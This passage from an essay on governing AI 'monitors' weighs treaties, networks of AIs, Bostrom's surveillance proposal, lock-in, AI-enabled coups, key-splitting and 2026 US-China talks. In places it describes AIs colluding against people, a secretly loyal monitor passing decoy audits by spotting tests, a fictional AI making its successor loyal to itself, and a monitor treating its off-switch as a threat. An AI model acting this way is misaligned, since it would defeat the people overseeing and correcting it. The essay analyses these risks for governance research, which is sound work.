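Sotala and Yampolskiy argued that even in a slow takeoff, general AIs would eventually hold great power, so enforcement "could not be left to just humans or narrow AIs". The enforcers would need safe general AIs of their own. Since a safe design might lead to a good outcome anyway, they thought researchers should work on finding one first. They were writing about proposals to fit general AIs into society under laws. A monitor that stopped anyone from building general AI would avoid the problem, but it would have to be nearly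 perfect, because a narrow monitor that missed one project might then face a general AI it could not handle. They thought Goertzel's stronger nanny had promise, but they were unsure whether its goals would be any easier to define than those of an AI with more freedom to act.

### Governments enforcing a treaty

A treaty gives the powers of a monitor to people and uses AI only as a tool. The most detailed version is the draft agreement that MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop work towards superintelligence until people knew how to proceed safely, but would leave existing AI applications in use.

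The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and places those above 10²² under supervision. Further training of an existing model has a separate limit of 10²³, because developers can add much ability to a finished model with relatively little computing. Owners of clusters with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to register the clusters and move them to sites that inspectors can watch. The draft also bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. Members could respond to serious violations, including those by countries outside the agreement, with measures that escalate from trade restrictions to sabotage or attacks on AI infrastructure.

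The limit of 16 chips, which seems very low, follows from the limit on training. At an average of 40 per cent of peak speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to carry out 10²⁴ operations. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, after three years the same chips could do equivalent training in about 67 days. The ban on research is meant to prevent this, but it is much harder to enforce than a limit on chips because an idea for a better algorithm can be written down in a notebook.

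A treaty helps most with the third and fifth conditions. Inspectors would only have to judge whether an undeclared cluster was too large, not whether an unfamiliar program was dangerous. Nobody would have to trust a superintelligence, and a fault in the treaty's software could not by itself give that software control of the world. Governments also have courts, police and customs officers, which help them stop projects on their own territory.

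AI could make the inspections more acceptable. Sotala and Yampolskiy report a suggestion by Shulman that machine inspectors could have unlimited access to a country's secrets but be able to report only whether the country had broken the treaty. Human inspectors would remember any other secrets they saw. Both sides would have to be sure that the machine inspector's software had no hidden channel for sending anything else, and current methods for examining large models could not establish that. Both sides might trust a simple program that they could read line by line, but it would be less able to interpret what it inspected.

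The first condition becomes harder to meet, because several governments have to agree before anyone builds the dangerous system. MIRI's team acknowledges that the political will does not exist, and that new methods of AI development could make the agreement less effective. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that governments may not act until some striking achievement, an "AGI Sputnik", convinces them, and that full human-level AI might then arrive before diplomats could finish negotiating. They add that developers who privately thought the rules absurd might follow only the letter of them, and that companies on both sides would lobby to change them.

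A single country that stayed out might defeat the agreement. Sotala and Yampolskiy also suggest that automation might make countries more self-reliant, so that trade sanctions would hurt them less. Enforcement would then depend more on the threat of attack, and the treaty would come to resemble deterrence between states. They still support regulation, because they consider an arms race one of the worst possible outcomes. Their position seems right even if some projects evaded the treaty. It would stop the largest projects first, and those are the most likely to reach superintelligence early, so it could still delay superintelligence by years. It would not provide the permanent protection that a perfect monitor could.

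### Many AIs instead of one

In December 2015, just after co-founding OpenAI, Sam Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that many AIs would probably restrain an occasional bad actor, just as most people are good and can together contain the few who are not. He contrasted this with a single AI far more powerful than anything else, which nothing could counter if it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued in an online debate in 2019 that people could build a second AI solely to neutralise a dangerous one. He thought the specialist would win if both had equal computing power, just as a virus can kill a far more intelligent human.

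On this view, no one has to build a monitor, so no single system has to be perfect. The first condition is largely met if companies sell capable AIs anyway. The fifth becomes easier to meet because a fault in one defender leaves the others in place. But no one is specifically responsible for looking for hidden projects, and a rogue AI may need to succeed only once.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, developed the idea more carefully in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that AI could reach superhuman ability as a large collection of services, each with a limited task, such as designing a chip or checking a proof. One service would develop new services, so AI research could speed itself up without any single program that rewrote itself and pursued its own plans. Drexler argued that the world need not be vulnerable to a superintelligent agent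 with bad aims, because by the time somebody built one, others could have used these services to secure their computers, factories and laboratories.

The argument depends on the defences being in place before the first dangerous agent. Turchin and colleagues consider services of this kind among the most promising routes, partly because the same tools could provide the surveillance needed to prevent rogue AIs. They also repeat the writer Gwern Branwen's objection that a tool which can act for itself is more efficient than one that waits for a person, so owners will keep turning tools into agents. Developers have since turned tools into agents.

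In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017), Christine Peterson, Mark Miller and Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with emerging technologies, warned against centralised solutions and treated trustworthy computer security as a precondition for everything else. Miller specialises in software in which each component can use only the files and functions it has been given. A malicious game, which on an ordinary computer may be able to read the user's email, could then reach only its own window and saved scores. If most of the world's important software worked this way, a rogue AI that took over one program would gain little, even if nobody had detected it. The drawback is that people would have to replace or repair an immense amount of old software.

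Turchin and colleagues compare a network of AIs to an immune system, which stops single cells from growing without limit. They think the network would need several things to succeed:

- many superhuman AIs must exist;
- the AIs must benefit from cooperating and have a peaceful way to settle disputes;
- their goals must differ enough that a mistake in one set of goals is not fatal;
- they must jointly police any AI that tries to improve itself without limit.

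They call the result a "multipolar singleton", and "singleton" fits because a network able to stop every dangerous project everywhere would have as much power over people as a single monitor. Its safety would depend on its members agreeing to stop such projects while disagreeing about most other things.

### Whether good AIs can keep up

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, tried to state exactly what defenders would need in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Suppose unsafe AIs control 1 per cent of the world's resources, and people with safe AIs control the other 99. He asked whether those people could expect to keep about 99 per cent of the influence over the future. They could if, for any plan an unsafe AI might follow, a group of people with the same amount of resources could follow an equivalent plan. The name comes from a proof that the second player in the board game Hex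 cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy.

Christiano used the assumption to find the ways it might fail, without claiming it was true. He began with the possibility that safe AIs are harder to build and so less capable. The effect depends heavily on the speed of growth. If the unsafe side starts with 1 per cent of the resources and doubles them every six months, while the safe side takes seven months to double its own, the unsafe side would take about 23 years to catch up. If the safe side took twelve months, the unsafe side would catch up in less than seven years. With doubling times of six days and twelve days, it would catch up in about 80 days. A large majority of safe AIs therefore gives people time to notice and respond in a slow takeoff, but very little in a fast one.

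Some plans would also work for an AI but not for people. People need air, food and a narrow range of temperatures, and software does not, so an AI could threaten to release a disease that would kill everyone without harming itself. Turchin and colleagues list two local acts that could quickly kill everybody even if most AIs were on the right side: detonating a large nuclear bomb designed to spread lasting fallout, and releasing an engineered virus. They think that enough AIs might be able to prevent this by watching one another closely, but that would still be a form of monitoring.

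### When attack is easier than defence

Whether many good AIs could stop a few bad ones depends on how many resources attack takes compared with defence, and this varies by field. The AI governance researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) that in computer security, growing investment can favour attackers at first and defenders later, as a simple model shows.

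Suppose a widely used program contains 100 security flaws, and attackers and defenders are equally good at finding them. Each side finds any given flaw with probability f, independently of the other, and the defenders repair every flaw they find before anyone can use it. Attackers can then use a flaw only if they find it and the defenders do not, which has probability f(1 − f).

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Average number of flaws attackers can use | Chance of at least one |
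|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

Better tools help attackers until each side finds half the flaws, and after that they help defenders. In the long run this supports Altman and LeCun, but the world would first have to survive the middle of the table, where attackers do best. The model also overestimates defenders, who take weeks to install repairs and often run old equipment that nobody can update. A third party with a leaked or open AI model would not need to be better than the defenders if it acted before they finished their repairs.

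Defenders gain less in biology. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020 and designed vaccines within weeks, but mass vaccination did not begin until December because trials and manufacturing took most of the year. A much more intelligent designer could have saved only the weeks spent on design. Better preparation, such as ready-built factories and clean air in buildings, would help more, and people would have to pay for it before any attack.

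Strategists who advise governments often assume that defence alone will not be enough. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* argues that against a rival state's project, offence or a credible threat of it is "likely the best defense", and calls for more cyberattack capability. If good AIs have to strike first to win, they need the surveillance and weapons that made a single monitor dangerous, and several groups will hold these capabilities instead of one.

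LeCun's specialist has a related limitation, because it must know which AI to neutralise, where that AI is running and how it works. A virus can kill a person, but people eradicated smallpox because they had time to study it. Equal computing power is of little use to a defender who learns of the attack after it has succeeded. Friendly programs sent out to hunt a hostile one could also do damage. In 2003 somebody released Welchia, a worm that removed the Blaster worm from infected computers and installed a security patch, but it generated so much traffic that it disrupted networks.

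### Defenders with the same fault

Having many defenders protects people only if the defenders fail independently. If five AIs check an important decision, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being unsafe, the chance that all five are unsafe is one in 100,000. If all five are copies of the same model, it is 10 per cent. Real systems would fall in between, because companies train their models on much the same text, use similar methods and sometimes train one model on another's output. If there were a 5 per cent chance that a shared method had made every model unsafe, adding more AIs could never bring the risk below 5 per cent.

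Defenders that are unsafe in different ways might still cooperate against people. Sotala and Yampolskiy question the hope that competition would make AIs behave well because each would depend on the goodwill of the others. They argue that cooperation is worthwhile only between parties of similar strength. A group of powerful AIs could deal honestly with each other and agree to exploit people, and studies of humans suggest that people who feel powerful care less about those without power. An AI would have reason to let others inspect it only while it needed them more than they needed it.

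Yudkowsky makes the point more strongly in *AGI Ruin*, arguing that sufficiently intelligent AIs could predict each other's behavior by reasoning about each other's code. They could then make reliable agreements that people could neither join nor detect, so a developer who set them against each other might in effect face a single opponent. Drexler had argued the opposite in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He thought people could easily prevent collusion between question-answering AIs by giving them different training and information, no shared memory, and rewards for exposing errors in each other's answers. With enough variety among the AIs, at least one would usually gain by reporting a conspiracy, which would make it fail.

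Drexler's method is the more practical guide for AIs that answer questions one at a time, because their designers control what each of them sees. It is less reassuring for agents that run for days and can reach a network, because it relies on keeping AIs separate. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated even though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They did have more reason to cooperate than rival watchers would, because they were running in the same tests with the same kind of goal.

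## Who would control the monitor, and how its rule would end

A monitor could carry out its instructions exactly as intended and still be a disaster for most people, depending on who writes them. If its orders are to find and stop dangerous AI projects, its controller decides what counts as dangerous, and could include an opposition party's encrypted servers because they might conceal a training run. The controller also decides who is exempt. If the monitor stops everyone else from building advanced AI, its controller has the only advanced AI in the world, along with whatever weapons and industries that AI makes possible. Making the monitor follow orders more reliably would not prevent this abuse, because it would also follow harmful orders.

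### Two ways to install it

When a critic objected that an AI nanny would require a world government, Goertzel partly agreed. He thought it was conceivable that one party would build the nanny and install it without asking anyone's permission, or that the most powerful governments would cooperate more closely than they did in 2011. He expected cooperation to become much easier once world leaders saw how serious the risks were.

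An installer that acted alone could move faster and give opponents less warning. But the unilateralist's curse applies, and rivals who heard of the plan would have reason to sabotage it. Nobody else could hold the installer to its promises. If it published reasonable orders for the monitor, outsiders could not check that the running system followed them, and the installer could change them the next day. Even a trustworthy installer would eventually hand control to a successor whom the rest of the world had not chosen.

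Governments have tried something like the cooperative route once. In 1946 the United States, then the only nuclear power, presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. It proposed an international authority that would control dangerous nuclear work everywhere, with inspections and punishments that no country could veto. The Americans would give up their bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted them to give up the bombs first, and the plan failed. A shared monitor raises the same dispute. If the leading state finishes the monitor before sharing control, the others must trust it in the meantime. If it shares control earlier, it gives up its lead.

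### Bostrom's case for watching everyone

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) gives the most general argument for accepting this kind of power. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If the urn holds a black ball and people keep drawing, they will eventually draw it, and they cannot put it back.

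The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing even the most widely condemned crimes;
- the world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when vital interests are at stake;
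- people's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom's main example is an imagined history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Secrecy fails because other physicists make the same discovery, confiscation fails because the materials are everywhere, and punishment does not deter people who are ready to die. If one person in a million would use such a bomb, a world of 8 billion would have about 8,000 such people, and the police would have to stop every one beforehand. Bostrom calls this preventive policing. He adds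 that global governance would also be necessary, because a single state that refused to police its people could endanger everyone, and because states themselves are tempted to use some technologies.

Self-improving AI fits the example only in part, since it could be dangerous even if nobody wanted to cause destruction. Bostrom's brief remarks on technologies with hidden dangers apply better. He writes that a cautious first developer of such a technology does not help if incautious ones rush in afterwards, unless somebody has stabilised the world in the meantime. A monitor's purpose would be to provide that stability.

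Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what intensive policing might involve. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" round the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI interprets the recordings in real time and sends anything suspicious to a monitoring station, where an officer can question the wearer or dispatch a drone or the police. Software blurs intimate body parts, and machines and people watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom supposes that the price might fall to about $140 per person per year. At that price, he calculates, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. For 8 billion people, that would be about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks the savings on crime could plausibly exceed the cost.

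The tags would help the authorities detect a small team working on a few rented machines, which satellites and chip counts cannot do. The authorities would see whatever people typed and whatever appeared on their screens, so encryption would not hide the work. The tags would be less useful if AI agents did the research themselves and people rarely looked at it.

Bostrom lists several dangers that he considers well known. Despots could use the system to protect themselves from rebellion, and an intolerant majority could impose its views on everyone. People who knew they were always being recorded might become cautious and dull. If a bad ideology took over a world government, no independent country would be left to show that there was a better way to live.

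Errors would also do serious harm. Bostrom suggests that after the loss of a few cities, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. The comparable error for an AI monitor would be closing harmless laboratories. This would harm each victim less, but if no AI catastrophe had happened, the public would have no proof that any of the closures were necessary, as it would after losing a city.

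Critics have disputed the premises as well as the remedy. The essay *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that technology need not keep advancing. The point about motives is fair for homemade bombs but weaker for AI, because developers could cause a catastrophe by accident. However, careless developers are easier to persuade than terrorists.

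In the discussion of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a reader complained that the essay treated Bostrom's proposal as a cure-all. Its author conceded some loose wording and agreed that Bostrom offers only one consideration in favour of surveillance and leaves the overall judgement open. Even so, Bostrom's argument supports people who would install a monitor by force. He writes that, as far as the vulnerable world hypothesis is concerned, one superpower dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency would in theory suffice.

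Bostrom also argues against waiting for the danger to become clear. During the Cold War both sides accepted that nuclear war was a real threat, yet decades of negotiation produced only limited disarmament. This counts against Goertzel's hope that leaders will cooperate once they see the risk. A surveillance system would take years to build, and the warning might come only days ahead, so one option is to build the system early and leave it mostly unused. Bostrom accepts that this creates "turnkey totalitarianism", a system that any later government could switch on. He answers that a careful project started in calm times might prevent a worse one started in a panic. That is plausible if the careful project is hard to misuse, but otherwise a panicked government would inherit a finished system.

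### How a regime could become permanent

Dictatorships have so far ended because rulers died, successors changed course, officials stopped obeying or other countries did better. Francisco Franco chose Juan Carlos as his successor in 1969, expecting him to continue the regime. Franco died in 1975, and Spain held free elections in 1977 with Juan Carlos as king.

An AI that enforced the rules would not age or need a successor. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and lock-in* that artificial general intelligence would make it technically feasible to preserve detailed specifications of many different sets of values, and to build institutions that would very probably pursue those values competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. This is lock-in, a state of affairs that later generations cannot change.

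Computers can preserve the monitor's orders exactly by comparing copies and repairing errors. Suppose that each year a given digit of the orders has an independent 1 per cent chance of being corrupted in any one copy. If three copies correct one another by majority vote every year, the chance that the wrong version wins in a given year is about 0.03 per cent. With eleven copies it is less than one in a billion. A human state's constitution has no such protection, because each generation of judges and officials interprets it anew.

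A monitor would have an unusual advantage in staying in power, because its main task, stopping anyone from building a rival AI, also removes the most likely challenger to its rule. A safe monitor also needs stable goals, so any mistake in them would last. The harm would depend on how much the goals cover. A monitor that only blocked large training runs would lock in one prohibition and one set of exemptions, which later generations might resent but could live with. Goertzel's AI nanny would also have orders about disease, death and scarcity, so it could lock in its designers' opinions about much of human life.

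Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that a locked-in regime would be feasible. Such a regime would also have to gain control of the world first, and its founders would have to want it to be permanent. But some founders would want that, and others might create a permanent regime by accident if they gave a monitor firm goals and no reliable way to revise them.

### Seizing the controls

The people who install a monitor may not keep control of it. In August 1991, Soviet officials tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, and Bostrom notes that at one point the plotters held all three briefcases used to authorise a nuclear launch. The coup collapsed within three days, partly because soldiers would not attack the crowds around the Russian parliament. A monitor that obeyed whoever held its controls would not refuse such an order.

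*Here Are The Pathways*, a LessWrong post that draws on *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, lists four ways a coup using AI could lead to totalitarian rule. A monitor could make each of them easier.

- **Overt loyalty:** the AI openly serves one leader. A president might place the monitor under the personal command of the head of state as an emergency measure and never reverse the decision.
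- **Secret loyalty:** somebody gives the AI a hidden aim of advancing one person or group. A monitor with such an aim might report every illicit project except those of one company.
- **Surveillance:** records collected to find AI projects would also show who was organising a strike or a protest.
- **Successful alignment to bad values:** the AI faithfully pursues its makers' aims, and those aims are bad.

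Secret loyalty would be especially hard to detect in a monitor, because a project it deliberately ignored would look the same as one that did not exist. The post mentions audits for secret loyalties. Inspectors could audit a monitor by setting up harmless decoys of hidden AI projects, making them appear to belong to different owners, and checking which ones it reported. If an honest monitor found each decoy 90 per cent of the time, it would miss all three decoys belonging to one company only once in a thousand trials. However, a dishonest monitor that could recognise decoys would report them all and pass the audit, and current systems already show some ability to tell when they are being tested.

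### A monitor that enforces a treaty

One way to keep any one party from controlling the monitor is for rival states to build it together and limit it to enforcing a treaty. The United States and China eventually try this in *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) offered as a forecast of one way events could go.

In the story, American companies have 70 per cent of the world's computing power in 2027 and China has 10 per cent. China fears losing the race and proposes arms control, but no agreement follows because American officials would rather widen their lead. Meanwhile, researchers at OpenBrain, a fictional American company, find circumstantial evidence that their most advanced system, Agent-4, is working against them. The company's leaders worry that a pause would let a Chinese rival two months behind overtake them. Agent-4 also plans to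 make its successor loyal to itself instead of to the company.

In *AI 2027*, the treaty comes in 2028, after the AIs have surpassed the people supervising them. Both countries adopt tamper-evident chips, which show whether anyone has interfered with them, and leave enforcement to a jointly designed AI called Consensus-1. Each government protects itself against the other, but the AIs advising them write the terms. According to Knowt's study notes on the scenario, the real bargain is between these AIs, whose aims differ from those of the people they claim to serve.

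A scenario can only show that such a failure is coherent, and its plot depends on guesses about how AI aims develop. But the weakness it describes is general. Two governments that distrust each other will each look for tricks that favour the other side, but both may overlook a flaw that favours neither, especially if they rely on the same kind of AI to check the design.

A treaty enforcer might also take on more work than its founders intended. In the comments on *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a later scenario, one reader describes Consensus-1, which began as the enforcer of a treaty on AI, as ruling the Earth with a robotic police force and guarding all property. It limits one AI to 25 per cent of the resources of space and another to 50 per cent, and distributes the remaining quarter to people through human institutions.

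Kokotajlo's team has since published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which puts the agreement before superintelligence. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a verified deal between the United States and China to ban runaway intelligence explosions, with superintelligence arriving only in 2040. People spend the decade before then working on safety, spreading the technology's power widely and keeping the arrangement reversible. Under this plan, people negotiate while they can still understand the systems involved, which removes the worst feature of the earlier treaty. But the leading state has less immediate reason to sign, because it may still expect to win.

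### Dividing the keys

Joint control can also mean that no state can use the monitor without the others. Bostrom suggests "structured transparency", a surveillance system that works only with permission from several independent parties and shows each official only the information needed for a legitimate purpose. Cryptographers can already split a digital key so that using it requires, for example, any three of its five holders.

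Requiring more keys makes abuse less likely but paralysis more likely. Suppose five states each hold a key, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of supporting an abusive order and a 20 per cent chance of refusing a justified one.

| Keys needed | Chance that an abusive order succeeds | Chance that a justified order fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 5 | 8% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 6% |
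| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 67% |

States do not decide independently, which weakens the case for requiring three of the five keys as a compromise. Allies vote together, and a keyholder whose own project is under suspicion will refuse to use its key. A rule requiring all five keys would let any keyholder protect its own laboratories, much as Russia in February 2022 vetoed a United Nations Security Council resolution condemning its invasion of Ukraine. The keyholders might also collude against other countries, for instance by exempting their own companies and closing those of the other 190 or so.

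Different powers could require different numbers of keys. Changing the monitor's rules might require all five, stopping a project three, and switching the monitor off only one. Letting any one keyholder switch it off would protect strongly against tyranny, but it would also let a state that was about to finish a secret project turn off the system meant to detect it. All these arrangements restrain the monitor's controllers, but they would not restrain a monitor that had escaped control.

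### An end date

Goertzel proposed the 200-year limit to prevent permanent rule, though he called the number somewhat arbitrary. He called the monitor a nanny because a nanny leaves once the children have grown up. When a critic asked what would happen after the 200 years, he replied that he had no idea, "and that's the whole point", because people would have had 200 years to decide. But the nanny must hand over to a more intelligent AI, so people would help choose their next ruler but might not govern themselves again.

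If nobody can overrule the monitor, its retirement depends on its own goals. Even a monitor with the goal of retiring might examine every candidate successor in year 200 and find none of them safe enough. It might be right, but people would have no independent way to tell. Its controllers could use the same argument to keep their positions.

People could instead keep enough force in reserve to destroy the monitor when its term ended. But a powerful state might also destroy a monitor that vulnerable, so it might fail to stop others from building an unsafe self-improving AI. People who wanted the monitor to retire would also have to keep control of the force for generations, while the monitor had the best surveillance in the world.

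The monitor's chips could also be designed to stop working unless several states signed a new licence each month, so its rule would end if the states did nothing. This seems the most promising design for the early years, when people still make the chips. A monitor that controlled robot factories could later build chips that needed no licence, and it might see the licence, like an off-switch, as a threat to its work.

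Human precedents for giving up power are mixed. The Roman Republic appointed dictators in emergencies for at most six months, and for centuries they generally gave up office while other people still held power in the state. Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC, after defeating his rivals' armies. Surveillance powers have often outlasted their original terms. The US Congress set several provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, but it extended the best-known one, on business records, which did not lapse until 2020.

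The danger would remain after the monitor's rule ended. If chips kept doubling in performance per dollar every two years, a project that cost $1 billion at the start would cost about $1 million after 20 years, even if the monitor had prevented all improvement in algorithms. Bostrom points out that a vulnerability closes only when people find an affordable protection against it or lose the ability to cause the harm. Otherwise the vulnerability is permanent, and ending the monitor's rule on a fixed date would bring back the original danger, with many more people able to cause it. Ending its rule when certain conditions are met makes more sense, but somebody has to decide whether they have been met, and the monitor would probably know more about that than anyone else.

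### What governments agreed in 2026

Governments have begun to discuss AI risks with each other, though on a far smaller scale than any of these designs. In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Washington, the two countries announced regular talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American statement, which announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese one, which describes the talks as an AI dialogue. Trump's administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the talks are not specifically about systems that far surpass people.

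In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US-China AI dialogue would let each side warn the other promptly about serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent says they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". China's state news agency gave a more general account, in which Xi called for AI to remain under human control. If the agreement holds, it might well rule out a monitor that attacked a foreign data centre without waiting for a human decision, even though such a monitor would act faster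 than one that waited.

Cooperation was also limited that week. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that on 16 November the United States had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and Beijing objected. A joint monitor would also need rules about rented computing, but in this case one rival imposed them on the other. In Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

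Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Companies monitor their models during training and use, an internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and a board committee makes sure problems get fixed. One commitment is to prevent models from breaking into other people's systems. The accord is voluntary and specifies no common auditor or single testing method, though the companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

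These measures could catch some unsafe projects inside the companies that signed, which are among the most likely to build a dangerous system first. Neither agreement provides shared monitoring or enforcement. Washington and Beijing have not agreed to count each other's chips, send inspectors or limit training runs, all of which MIRI's draft treaty would require. Each government will learn of an incident only if the other notices it and chooses to report it. The companies' auditors will look only at the companies that hired them. A small developer hiding in a third country would fall outside both arrangements unless one of the two governments found it, and neither has promised the other that it would then act.
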